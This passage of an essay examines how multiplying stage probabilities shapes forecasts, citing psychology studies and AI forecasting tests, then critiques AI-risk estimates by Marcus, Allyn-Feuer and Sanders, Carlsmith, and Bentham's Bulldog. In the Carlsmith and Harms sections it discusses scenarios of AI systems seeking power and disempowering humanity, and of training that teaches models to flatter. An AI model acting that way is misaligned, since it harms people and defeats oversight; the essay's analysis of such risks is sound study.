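Modest numbers add up quickly here:

| Probability of each route | 5 routes | 10 routes | 20 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

Suppose an outcome can be reached by ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance. Its probability is about 18%. Someone who avoids very small probabilities and gives each route 10% will arrive at about 65%. Reluctance to give probabilities near 0% or 100% therefore inflates the estimate for a long list of routes, just as it lowers the estimate for a long chain of stages.

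Dependence between routes can make this calculation wrong too. Suppose all ten routes need the same scientific breakthrough, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route has a probability of 10% overall, so a forecaster who says 10% is right about every one of them. But the formula for independent routes gives the outcome a probability of 65%, when the true figure is just under 20% because the outcome can't happen without the breakthrough.

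Designers of AI forecasting systems have run into this problem. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers news reports, links them into chains of cause and effect, and combines the chains with the formula above. Several chains often rest on the same fact, and counting them separately makes the system overconfident. The system therefore discards any chain that shares too many links with a stronger one pointing the same way.

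People rarely write out such a calculation for the future of AI. More often they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and let the listener conclude that the total probability must be high. Cryonics can be analysed in both ways. A sceptic can list everything that has to go right, from paying the fees to remaining preserved in a freezer for the next century. An enthusiast can list the ways a future technician might recover a memory, such as reading it from the brain atom by atom or inferring it from the shapes of nearby cells, and ask how likely it is that all of them will fail.

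### What people do with chains and lists

The oldest relevant experiment supports multiplying probabilities. Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the series by the probability of its parts. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

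Three bets with marbles show how this could mislead somebody:

| Bet | True chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, putting the marble back each time | 52% |

Someone with the bias Bar-Hillel found would find the second bet attractive because of the 90% and the third unattractive because of the 10%, although the third is the best of the three. Practice with the individual events may not remove this bias. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more experience of the individual events, and the participants' estimates for the combinations followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high.

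Someone who hears six plausible steps and forms an overall impression will probably overestimate the chance that they all happen. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects that. Yudkowsky's forecaster makes a different mistake by giving the steps probabilities that are too low before multiplying them. Bar-Hillel's gamblers could not make that mistake about the marbles in a bag. Her result therefore supports Kaufman on the arithmetic but leaves open whether people can judge the probability of each step.

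Other experiments tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Some experienced mechanics saw a full diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch. Another group saw a diagram with three of the named branches missing. This group should have assigned the breakdowns from those branches to "all other problems", but their estimate for that category rose by only half the expected amount. People who were not mechanics noticed the gap even less.

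Suppose, using invented numbers, that the missing branches account for 30 breakdowns in 100 and "all other problems" for 10. On the shortened diagram, "all other problems" should then account for 40. Judging by their behaviour, the mechanics would assign it about 25 and spread the remaining 15 over the causes they could see.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people largely fail to think of causes that a fault-tree diagram doesn't show them. This counts against both sides in the dispute over AI forecasts. Few people will think of omitted routes or delays, so a list of necessary stages that mentions no other routes will tend to make the estimated probability too low, and a story that leaves out possible delays will tend to make it too high.

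Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a general account of such effects. It proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people tend to judge it more probable. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less probable. As with the Linda problem, the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies.

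This bears on Kaufman's method because he asked people about failures. People will probably give fifteen named ways for cryonics to fail a larger combined probability than they would give failure if asked only "Will it fail?" The larger total isn't necessarily wrong, since people answering the single question may overlook some of the dangers. These experiments show that the two answers differ, but only a record of what happened could show which is better.

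Psychologists have found a similar effect when people divide 100% among several categories. People tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. Suppose the question is whether some AI milestone will arrive by the end of 2029, in the 2030s, or later if at all. Equal shares give the earliest period 33%. If the questioner splits that period into 2027, 2028 and 2029, equal shares give those three years 60% together. A stage has two outcomes, success and failure, so an equal share is 50%. Silver gave all six stages 50%, though he also had reasons for that figure.

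These effects don't always run in the same direction. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the probabilities given to the parts added up to more than the whole's in some cases and less in others. AI models vary too. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two systems on how probable they thought it was that each of three labels applied to an item. Exactly one label applied, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. One system's totals averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items, while the other's averaged 0.71. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) reports a related fault in models that answer questions about images. Regrouping the possible answers changed the models' probabilities, though less when a model was at least 90% sure of its answer. Always raising a forecast, or always lowering it, therefore won't correct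 for the way the question was divided.

### When splitting a question improves the answer

The most direct test of splitting is in MacGregor and Armstrong's *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Some people guessed each quantity directly. Others estimated several components, which the researchers multiplied together. The error ratios below show how many times too high or too low the estimates typically were, so a ratio of 1 would be perfect.

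| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct guess | Error ratio, multiplied parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the United States per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| American bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the United States per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
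| American presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting an estimate into parts helped with five of the six very large quantities, often enormously, but hurt with three of the four smaller ones. For the Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about the parts as much as about the total, so splitting replaced one hard question with three or four.

MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting an estimate into parts is less useful than earlier researchers had thought. It helps when people have little idea of the answer and can judge the parts more easily than the whole. It works better when the errors in the parts tend to cancel. Errors in the same direction compound, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

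People in the study estimated quantities, not probabilities, which limits how far the results apply to AI. A direct guess at the number of car accidents can be wrong by a factor of 93. If the true probability of a core outcome is 30%, no overestimate can be wrong by more than a factor of about three, so splitting the forecast into stages has less error to remove, at least when people overestimate. Overestimates can be much larger for very rare events, and MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that a tiny probability, such as the chance of dying from botulism next year, might also count as an extreme value. If so, stage-by-stage forecasting is most useful when people have trouble telling whether an outcome's probability is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

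Recent tests have used AI models as forecasters. These tests measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 forecasting questions. Telling the models to decompose the event made no significant difference, and neither did telling them to make a Fermi estimate, which combines rough guesses about the parts of a problem. In a second experiment, a prompt written by expert forecasters made the forecasts clearly worse. It instructed the model to think of two or three statements that would change the probability if true, give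 new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final answer. The prompt did not include a step for estimating how likely each statement was, so a model that followed it had no probabilities to multiply the conditional ones by.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a newer test. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the main question. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The researchers repeatedly resampled the questions to see how far chance could explain the gain, and the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. The improvement came from better calibration: events given a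 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. However, the model became slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

That test did not multiply the sub-forecasts together. Gemini could use them in any way, and it also had more research, some of it two days more recent. The result supports Kaufman's claim that a list of steps makes a forecaster think things through, but it doesn't show that multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a good forecast.

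A list of stages can also include the wrong ones. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked AI models to name in advance the sub-questions on which their own repeated forecasts would disagree. For a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model named free throws, but its forecasts differed over things like how often Iowa State had forced opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. Across 59 games and 15 other events, the predicted sub-questions matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have. The study tested only where forecasts disagree, and a stage can be essential even if every forecast agrees about it. Still, a forecaster who chooses the stages before doing the research may well put most of the effort into the wrong ones.

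### Four checks

Kaufman and Yudkowsky could probably agree on how to examine a multiplied forecast, even if they disagree about whether to make one. Suppose a town has announced plans for a railway station by 2035, and a forecaster thinks five things have to happen:

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| The council approves its share of the money | 60% |
| The railway operator agrees | 50% |
| The town buys the land | 70% |
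| A property developer contributes | 50% |
| Builders finish on time | 40% |

The product is 4.2%.

Some stages may not be necessary. The developer's money would help, for example, but the council could borrow instead. If the builders have a 20% chance of finishing on time without the developer, the chance of success once the town has the land is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 30%, rather than the 20% implied by the original list. The overall chance of success rises to 6.3%.

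Each probability should be conditional on the earlier stages having happened. The forecaster chose 70% for the land based on how often owners refuse to sell. But if the council and the operator have both committed, the town can probably force a sale, so 90% is more reasonable. This raises the total to 8.1%.

The forecaster may have missed alternative routes. For example, the national government might build a station there as part of a new line, whatever the town does. If there is a 5% chance of this when the town's own plan fails, the total probability of a station becomes 0.081 + 0.919 × 0.05, or about 12.7%. Someone adding several such routes would have to make sure that they didn't all depend on the same budget.

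A forecaster can check whether the result agrees with a direct estimate, as Yudkowsky did when he compared Silver's stages with the betting markets. The forecaster should make the direct estimate before listing the stages, because the list will influence it, and should base it on similar cases where there are any. It also helps to leave the arithmetic to a computer. The AI forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) has instructions to do this with chains of conditional probabilities, and a warning that "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess".

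MacGregor found in earlier work with Sarah Lichtenstein that when the two answers differ, people tend to split the difference. Looking for the reason they differ seems to work better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) reconciled sets of AI forecasts that contradicted each other, such as a higher chance of winning an election by at least five points than by at least one. Adjusting the numbers mechanically to obey the rules of probability improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling them improved it by 9.3%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers withheld the reasoning.

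Suppose that 5 of 20 similar towns got a station in time. That is 25%, about twice the forecaster's 12.7%. But if the count included only towns whose councils had already approved the money, all 20 had passed the first stage. Given that approval, the forecaster's figure is about 18%, or three or four stations among 20 towns. Five is close enough that neither number needs to change.

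## AI forecasts that were multiplied out

Several people have multiplied out real forecasts about AI, and their answers range from about 5% to almost zero. The four checks applied to the invented railway station example also apply to these estimates.

### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

When Marcus called *AI 2027* a house of improbable longshots, he complained that its authors had not put a probability on each one. He named some that he had in mind, such as making AI reliable, inventing neuralese recurrence, a very specific set of political choices, and humans going down without a fight. Then he offered a calculation of his own. Suppose there are eight such conditions, each with a 1 in 20 chance, and the story needs all of them:

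0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

Marcus called the chance, about 4 in 100 billion, "indistinguishable from zero" and thought an asteroid was vastly more likely to hit him.

Marcus meant this as an illustration. He never listed the eight conditions or argued for the 5%, which he thought generous "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous", and he assumed that the conditions were independent "for simplicity". The outcome was also very specific, since the race ending closes in 2035 with tame human-like creatures having replaced humanity. The number is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will soon outperform the best human researchers. In the same essay, Marcus doubted that AGI would arrive within three years but would not promise that it was more than ten years away.

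A tiny probability is reasonable for an ending like that. But the calculation gets most of its smallness from independence, which Marcus's own examples make doubtful. If AI became reliable enough to do research, somebody would be more likely to invent a better form of memory for it. If AI became far more capable than people, people would be more likely to lose without much of a fight. The table keeps every condition at 5% and changes only how strongly the conditions depend on a shared cause:

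| Link between the eight conditions | Chance that all eight hold |
|---|---|
| None: they are independent | 1 in 26 billion |
| A shared cause, itself 10% likely, raises each to 40% | 1 in 15,000 |
| A shared cause, itself 5% likely, raises each to 80% | 1 in 120 |
| They all hold or all fail together | 1 in 20 |

In the middle two rows, each condition has about a 1% chance without the shared cause, so its overall chance stays at 5%. The answer in the third row is more than 200 million times the answer in the first. So someone could agree with Marcus about each condition separately and still give the whole ending any probability up to 5%.

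Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary for a broader claim. Marcus objects, for instance, to the story's assumption that car factories can easily switch to making robots. If they can't, this ending fails or comes late, but people could still lose control of AI in some other way. His point about this ending is sound, though his calculation exaggerates it. A critic arguing against the general danger would need a new calculation with different stages.

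### A 0.4% chance by 2043

Two years before Marcus asked for an analysis with a probability on every longshot, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote one on a related question, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, a physicist by training, worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting tournaments.

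The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took "human cost" to mean $25 an hour, robot bodies included, and called this transformative AGI. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had:

| Event | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
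| Somebody invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| Somebody invents a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 90% |
| The world massively expands production of chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
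| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The first five events have about a 1% chance of all happening by 2043. The other five, which all involve avoiding bad luck or deliberate delay, have a combined chance of about 38%.

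The lowest estimate, 16%, is for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Matching that with the chips of 2023 would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so costs had to fall by a factor of at least 100,000. They expected better hardware to cut costs by a factor of no more than about 100 within 15 years. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AI that needs less computation than a brain. They were very unsure how much computation AGI would need, and gave an 80% chance that it was within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's figure, in either direction.

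Their second stage concerns training time. People need 20 to 30 years to become chemists or lawyers, and each lesson builds on earlier ones. An AI chef that improves its recipe after every soufflé can't bake a hundred, one at a time, any faster than a human chef can. If AGI learned at the human pace, the first AI chemists and lawyers might not start work until 2073, even if the right algorithms and hardware were ready by 2043.

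### How they answered the charge in advance

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed Silver's six stages. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They considered whether they had overlooked other routes or used unconditional probabilities, and declared themselves "innocent of both sins".

On the first point, they had worded the stages broadly enough that almost any algorithm would qualify. On the second, they said that some of their estimates would have been quite different without the conditions, and in some cases higher. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, companies build chip factories much faster than today, but frightened governments are more likely to regulate AI and threatened rivals are more likely to start a war. This is a good reply to the claim that proper conditioning always raises the probabilities of later stages.

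They also argued that the list of stages can't be a trick that makes everything look improbable, because it gives 41% for 2100. That is true, but it is a weak test of the 0.4%. For 2100 they dropped one stage and put every other stage at 75% or higher. Their estimates for 2100 could also be sensible while those for the nearer date are too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had suspected that the answer would be below 10%, but they were surprised when the product came to a fraction of 1%. They chose to trust the multiplication over their intuition. In an appendix, they tried to make the result look less extreme by listing 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it. Counting these equally gives a neutral starting point of 9%. They conceded that somebody could just as well list 20 futures with it and two without, and start from 91%. The starting point depends on who writes the list, as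 in the experiments where people gave every listed category a similar share.

The robots are a necessary stage only because the contest's definition is so demanding. As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read it, the definition excludes AI that could cheaply do half of all human work. It also excludes AI that matched human intelligence and wrote well-cited scientific papers but cost too much to run. An AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers needs no robot body and could be worth paying far more than $25 an hour for, so 0.4% is not an estimate of the probability of *AI 2027*'s core outcome.

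Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later overlooked this limit themselves. Early on they excluded catastrophes in which an AI performs a single extraordinary feat, such as designing a lethal virus, because the price of ordinary labour is irrelevant to those. Yet they concluded with "a fair degree of certainty" that the fundamental problems of AI risk would not become pressing within twenty years. Their ten stages can't support that conclusion, because a catastrophe of the excluded kind could skip several of them.

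### What readers objected to

Online commenters criticized particular stages, and one of the two authors replied to many of the criticisms. Much of the 30% chance of derailment by war came from the possibility that China would invade Taiwan and cut off most of the world's AI chips. But that estimate assumes the world has already massively expanded chip production, which is an earlier stage, and one reader pointed out that Taiwan would then probably matter much less. The author called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate may have relied too heavily on where the factories are today.

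The same reader thought the estimate for regulation had a similar fault. Heavy regulation would slow both algorithms and hardware, so if both have arrived on time, governments have probably not regulated heavily.

The same reader also objected to the timing. If the first five events have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the few futures where they do happen, they will mostly finish just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or a pandemic to interfere. The author replied that the derailments come earlier. The first five probabilities give the chance of success if nothing goes badly wrong on the way, and the last five give the chance that nothing does. That setup is consistent, but the reader noticed that the essay sometimes justified the derailments by assuming that AGI already existed. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had imagined Russia lashing out after an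 American company invents AGI. The author answered that some kind of AGI would come well before the cheap, transformative kind.

The reader's most damaging point was that the list has five ways for bad luck to stop a world that is on track and none for good luck to help a world that isn't. The reader suggested an international race to build AGI, a superintelligent but expensive AI that makes crucial scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. If each of these has an independent 5% chance of putting a failing world back on track, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%, and the total becomes:

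0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14

That is more than 30 times the original answer. Even at 1% each, the total would be about 3%. The reader admitted that the comparison overstates what good luck could do, because on the authors' numbers most worlds miss the deadline by decades and would need an enormous push to meet it. The author replied that they had not assigned explicit probabilities to these possibilities, and that anyone who does will get much higher numbers.

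A different reader objected to the stage about learning, arguing that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once and combine what they learn, and that this only has to shorten training by a factor of ten or so. The author answered that the bottleneck is real-world experience. Driverless-car companies can simulate billions of miles but still have to put fleets of real cars on the road, and the author struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on many children at once. Still, the author was "pretty open" to a higher probability.

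Several critics also thought that the first few stages describe a single trend. An algorithm that learns quickly will usually be cheaper to train, and one that controls robots well makes the robots more useful. One critic asked how the cost stage could be as low as 16% when it assumes that algorithms for transformative AGI already exist, since companies would surely use them to make AI cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had considered this, and pointed out that steam engines helped to mine the coal that powered steam engines, and computers helped to design better computers, yet progress stayed gradual. The chain rule can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how technology develops.

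### The early stages at the end of 2026

The 60% estimate for algorithms rested partly on four things AI had been slow to master: walking, driving, reading medical scans, and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that something fundamental was missing. As of December 2026, general-purpose models can solve research problems in mathematics and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at plenty of work people do from home, and their success on a computer is little evidence that AI could do the job of a summer camp counsellor, one of the essay's hard cases. But a 40% chance that nobody will have the right algorithms by 2043 now looks high.

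The cost estimate has held up less well. An AI that needed as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain would have cost at least $250,000 an hour to run on 2023 chips. Today's models do a good deal of skilled computer work for far less. Programming uses only some of a brain's abilities, and the 16% estimate already included the possibility that AI needs far less computation than a brain, but that possibility now deserves more weight than they gave it. They also projected that computing power per dollar would grow about 27% a year, but the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling much faster.

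If a forecaster raises the probabilities of the first three stages to 90%, 80% and 60% and keeps the rest, the total becomes 4.5%, about eleven times the original estimate but still below the judges' range. Most of the remaining doubt comes from robots, chip factories, regulation and war, and better chatbots and coding agents are only indirect evidence about those. Progress since 2023 also doesn't refute the forecast itself, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning advances within twenty years and predicted only that these would fall short of a very high bar.

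### Carlsmith's six premises

A low probability of catastrophe deserves closer checking than a low probability of cheap robots, because people may use it to decide how much to worry. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy and gave each of his six premises a probability that assumed the earlier premises were true.

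Nate Soares, whose objection to Carlsmith's method came up earlier, gave quick estimates for the same premises. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did so too:

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 85% | 80% |
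| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **69%** | **1%** |

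Carlsmith acknowledged the usual objections to multiplying stages. Because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, he called his 5% estimate a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

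Carlsmith also reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If the number of stages had been lowering the estimate, we would expect the shorter list to give a higher one. He gave this agreement little weight because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares feared that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflected its multi-stage format. He described how someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability near 50%, so an argument with *n* stages ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the results for three stages (12.5%) and six (about 1.6%).

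Soares found signs of the same problem in his own estimates. He had given the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall, but his estimates for the six-premise version came to 69%. He concluded that he had not raised his probabilities for the later stages enough, and he thought the true figure was higher than either.

Carlsmith had also reversed his argument and estimated the chance that humanity would be fine, which came to about 95%. Soares replied that this was not a proper test, because the reversed version lists only ways to escape, any one of which is enough. He said a proper test would list things that survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and a research community that takes safety seriously and is good at it (60%). Multiplying these illustrative probabilities gives humanity a 22.5%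 chance of surviving.

But these stages aren't all necessary either. Carlsmith pointed out that a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem, and that people might survive even if AGI came in less than 20 years. His example of an event that does require several separate unlikely things was winning the lottery and, shortly afterward, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He considered three stages close to the minimum for an AI catastrophe: somebody builds advanced AI, safety turns out to be hard, and people fail to make the AI safe.

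Soares objected more specifically to the fifth premise, in which Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that AI systems which had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. Soares doubted that many systems would be powerful enough to do that much damage but too weak to disempower humanity. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He counted covid as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and was sure it would not lead to a worldwide ban on risky virus research. Carlsmith found the covid example fairly compelling and said he had been thinking about raising his probability for the fifth premise, though he still expected bans and international agreements if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

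By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing this gives no new figures for the individual premises. Raising the fifth from 40% to 80% would alone have brought the estimate above 10%.

The superforecasters moved the total in the other direction. They gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and gave the last three much lower ones. The largest proportional gap is at the fifth premise, to which they gave 5% and he gave 40%. Multiplying their six figures gives only 0.2%, a fifth of the overall probability they gave. The two results can differ because the typical answer at each stage can come from a different person. Carlsmith changed his mind only a little after reading their reasons, but the list of premises showed that he and they disagreed mainly about what happens after AI starts to misbehave.

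### Five ways to be saved

Five years after Carlsmith's report, much the same argument took place over a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. He had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in 2026 and quoted the blogger's five stages:

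| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog called himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the question, but he still thought AI was more likely than a car crash to kill his readers.

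He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, saying he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He also argued that his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who has survived three stages will very likely survive the rest, whereas misaligned AI that has got past the early safeguards might still fail to kill everyone.

Harms answered that people don't escape the fallacy just by telling themselves that they are conditioning. He noticed that Bentham's Bulldog had also recommended taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging the step by general experience rather than its details. To show where this can lead, Harms supposed that humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and that a 99% chance of surviving any one year feels like a modest guess. The chance that AI kills everyone within the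 century is then 63%. Someone estimating the fourth stage has already assumed a particular and rather strange world, in which people have built superintelligence and two kinds of safety work have failed, and there is little general experience to judge it by.

The second and third stages are the clearest place to look for a mistake, because both depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. If ordinary training fails, that is evidence that the problem is hard and that better methods may fail too. For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the problem is easy. Ordinary training works 95% of the time if it is easy and 12% of the time if it is hard, which gives the blogger's 70% overall. Better methods work 95% of the time if it is easy and 40% if it is hard. Before either is tried, better methods are about 79% likely to work. After ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably hard,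 and the figure drops to 46%.

Bentham's Bulldog may already have allowed for this and may believe that better methods would work on most hard problems. He gives both stages the same 70%, which is a reason to suspect that he didn't allow for it, but not proof.

Harms attacked the second stage more directly. He doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers people like, would play much part in making superintelligence, and he argued that it teaches models to flatter. Another reader then suggested that the blogger had been using the term loosely for all ordinary safety training. Harms added a note admitting that, if so, much of his section on the subject might fail. He and the blogger would then have been arguing about different stages.

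Bentham's Bulldog and Harms did clear up the first stage. Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the 10% was the chance that nobody would build superintelligence until the very distant future, including because of a worldwide ban, though it had sounded like a claim about the near future. Harms thought 10% was wild for so long a period. He also objected to counting a possible ban as a reason for calm, and took this as a sign of how much a single overall probability can hide.

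The list also leaves out other routes to disaster. Harms mentioned people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human control in which no AI ever attacks anyone. Bentham's Bulldog had given the first an 8% chance, three times the product of his five stages. He could reasonably leave it out of an estimate of extinction from misalignment, but an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is overall should include it, which would bring the total to about 10%.

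### Objections that change a number

Some of these objections would change the totals far more than others. The new figures below are only examples, apart from the three 5% chances, which a critic proposed, and the 8%, which is the blogger's own:

| Original estimate | Objection | Example of a revision | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 0.4% | War over Taiwan matters less once chip production has expanded | Avoiding war: 70% to 90% | 0.5% |
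| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 0.4% | Many copies of an AI can learn at once | Fast learning: 40% to 80% | 0.8% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 0.4% | Good luck could rescue a world that is off track | Three new routes at 5% each | 14% |
| Carlsmith, 5% | AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage can probably do far worse | Fifth premise: 40% to 80% | 10% |
| Bentham's Bulldog, 2.6% | If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably hard | Better methods work: 70% to 46% | 4.7% |
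| Bentham's Bulldog, 2.6% | People could misuse an obedient AI | One new route at 8% | 10% |

The objection about Taiwan is probably the most clearly correct of these, since one of the authors accepted it, but it barely matters. Omitted routes matter much more when the original product is small. Adding a 14% route to an estimate of 0.4% makes the ten stages almost irrelevant to the total, so the argument ought to move to whether 5% is a fair figure for a rescue by good luck.

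Soares's observation about 1 in 2ⁿ is harder to assess. Carlsmith's total is what six equal stages of 61% would give. The equivalent is ten stages of 58% for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and five stages of 48% for Bentham's Bulldog. All three percentages are close enough to 50% to make Soares's suspicion reasonable. But a person with good reasons for moderate doubt at every stage would produce the same pattern, and the ten estimates for 2043 range from 16% to 95%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were hardly giving every stage a default guess. The pattern is a reason to re-examine the stages, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

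Other critics at first named the fallacy without saying which stages they disputed. In a later discussion of *AI 2027*, one person dismissed the 0.4% as an example of the fallacy, which they said lets people reach "arbitrarily low probabilities" by dividing an event up and assuming that the parts are uncorrelated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had not assumed this, since they used conditional probabilities. Another participant replied that the critic simply disagreed with those probabilities and was guessing at the reasons for them. The critic named the stages for learning and cost only when pressed, and the two then argued about AI itself.

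Naming the disputed stage doesn't help if the critic misdescribes it. One opponent of Carlsmith's estimate mocked him for allowing only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Another reader, who also thought Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, pointed out that his second premise concerns strong incentives to build a much more narrowly defined kind of system. That reader would have given the premise 90% or perhaps 95%. At 95%, Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 6.1%.

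## Which details must come true, and what a missed step does

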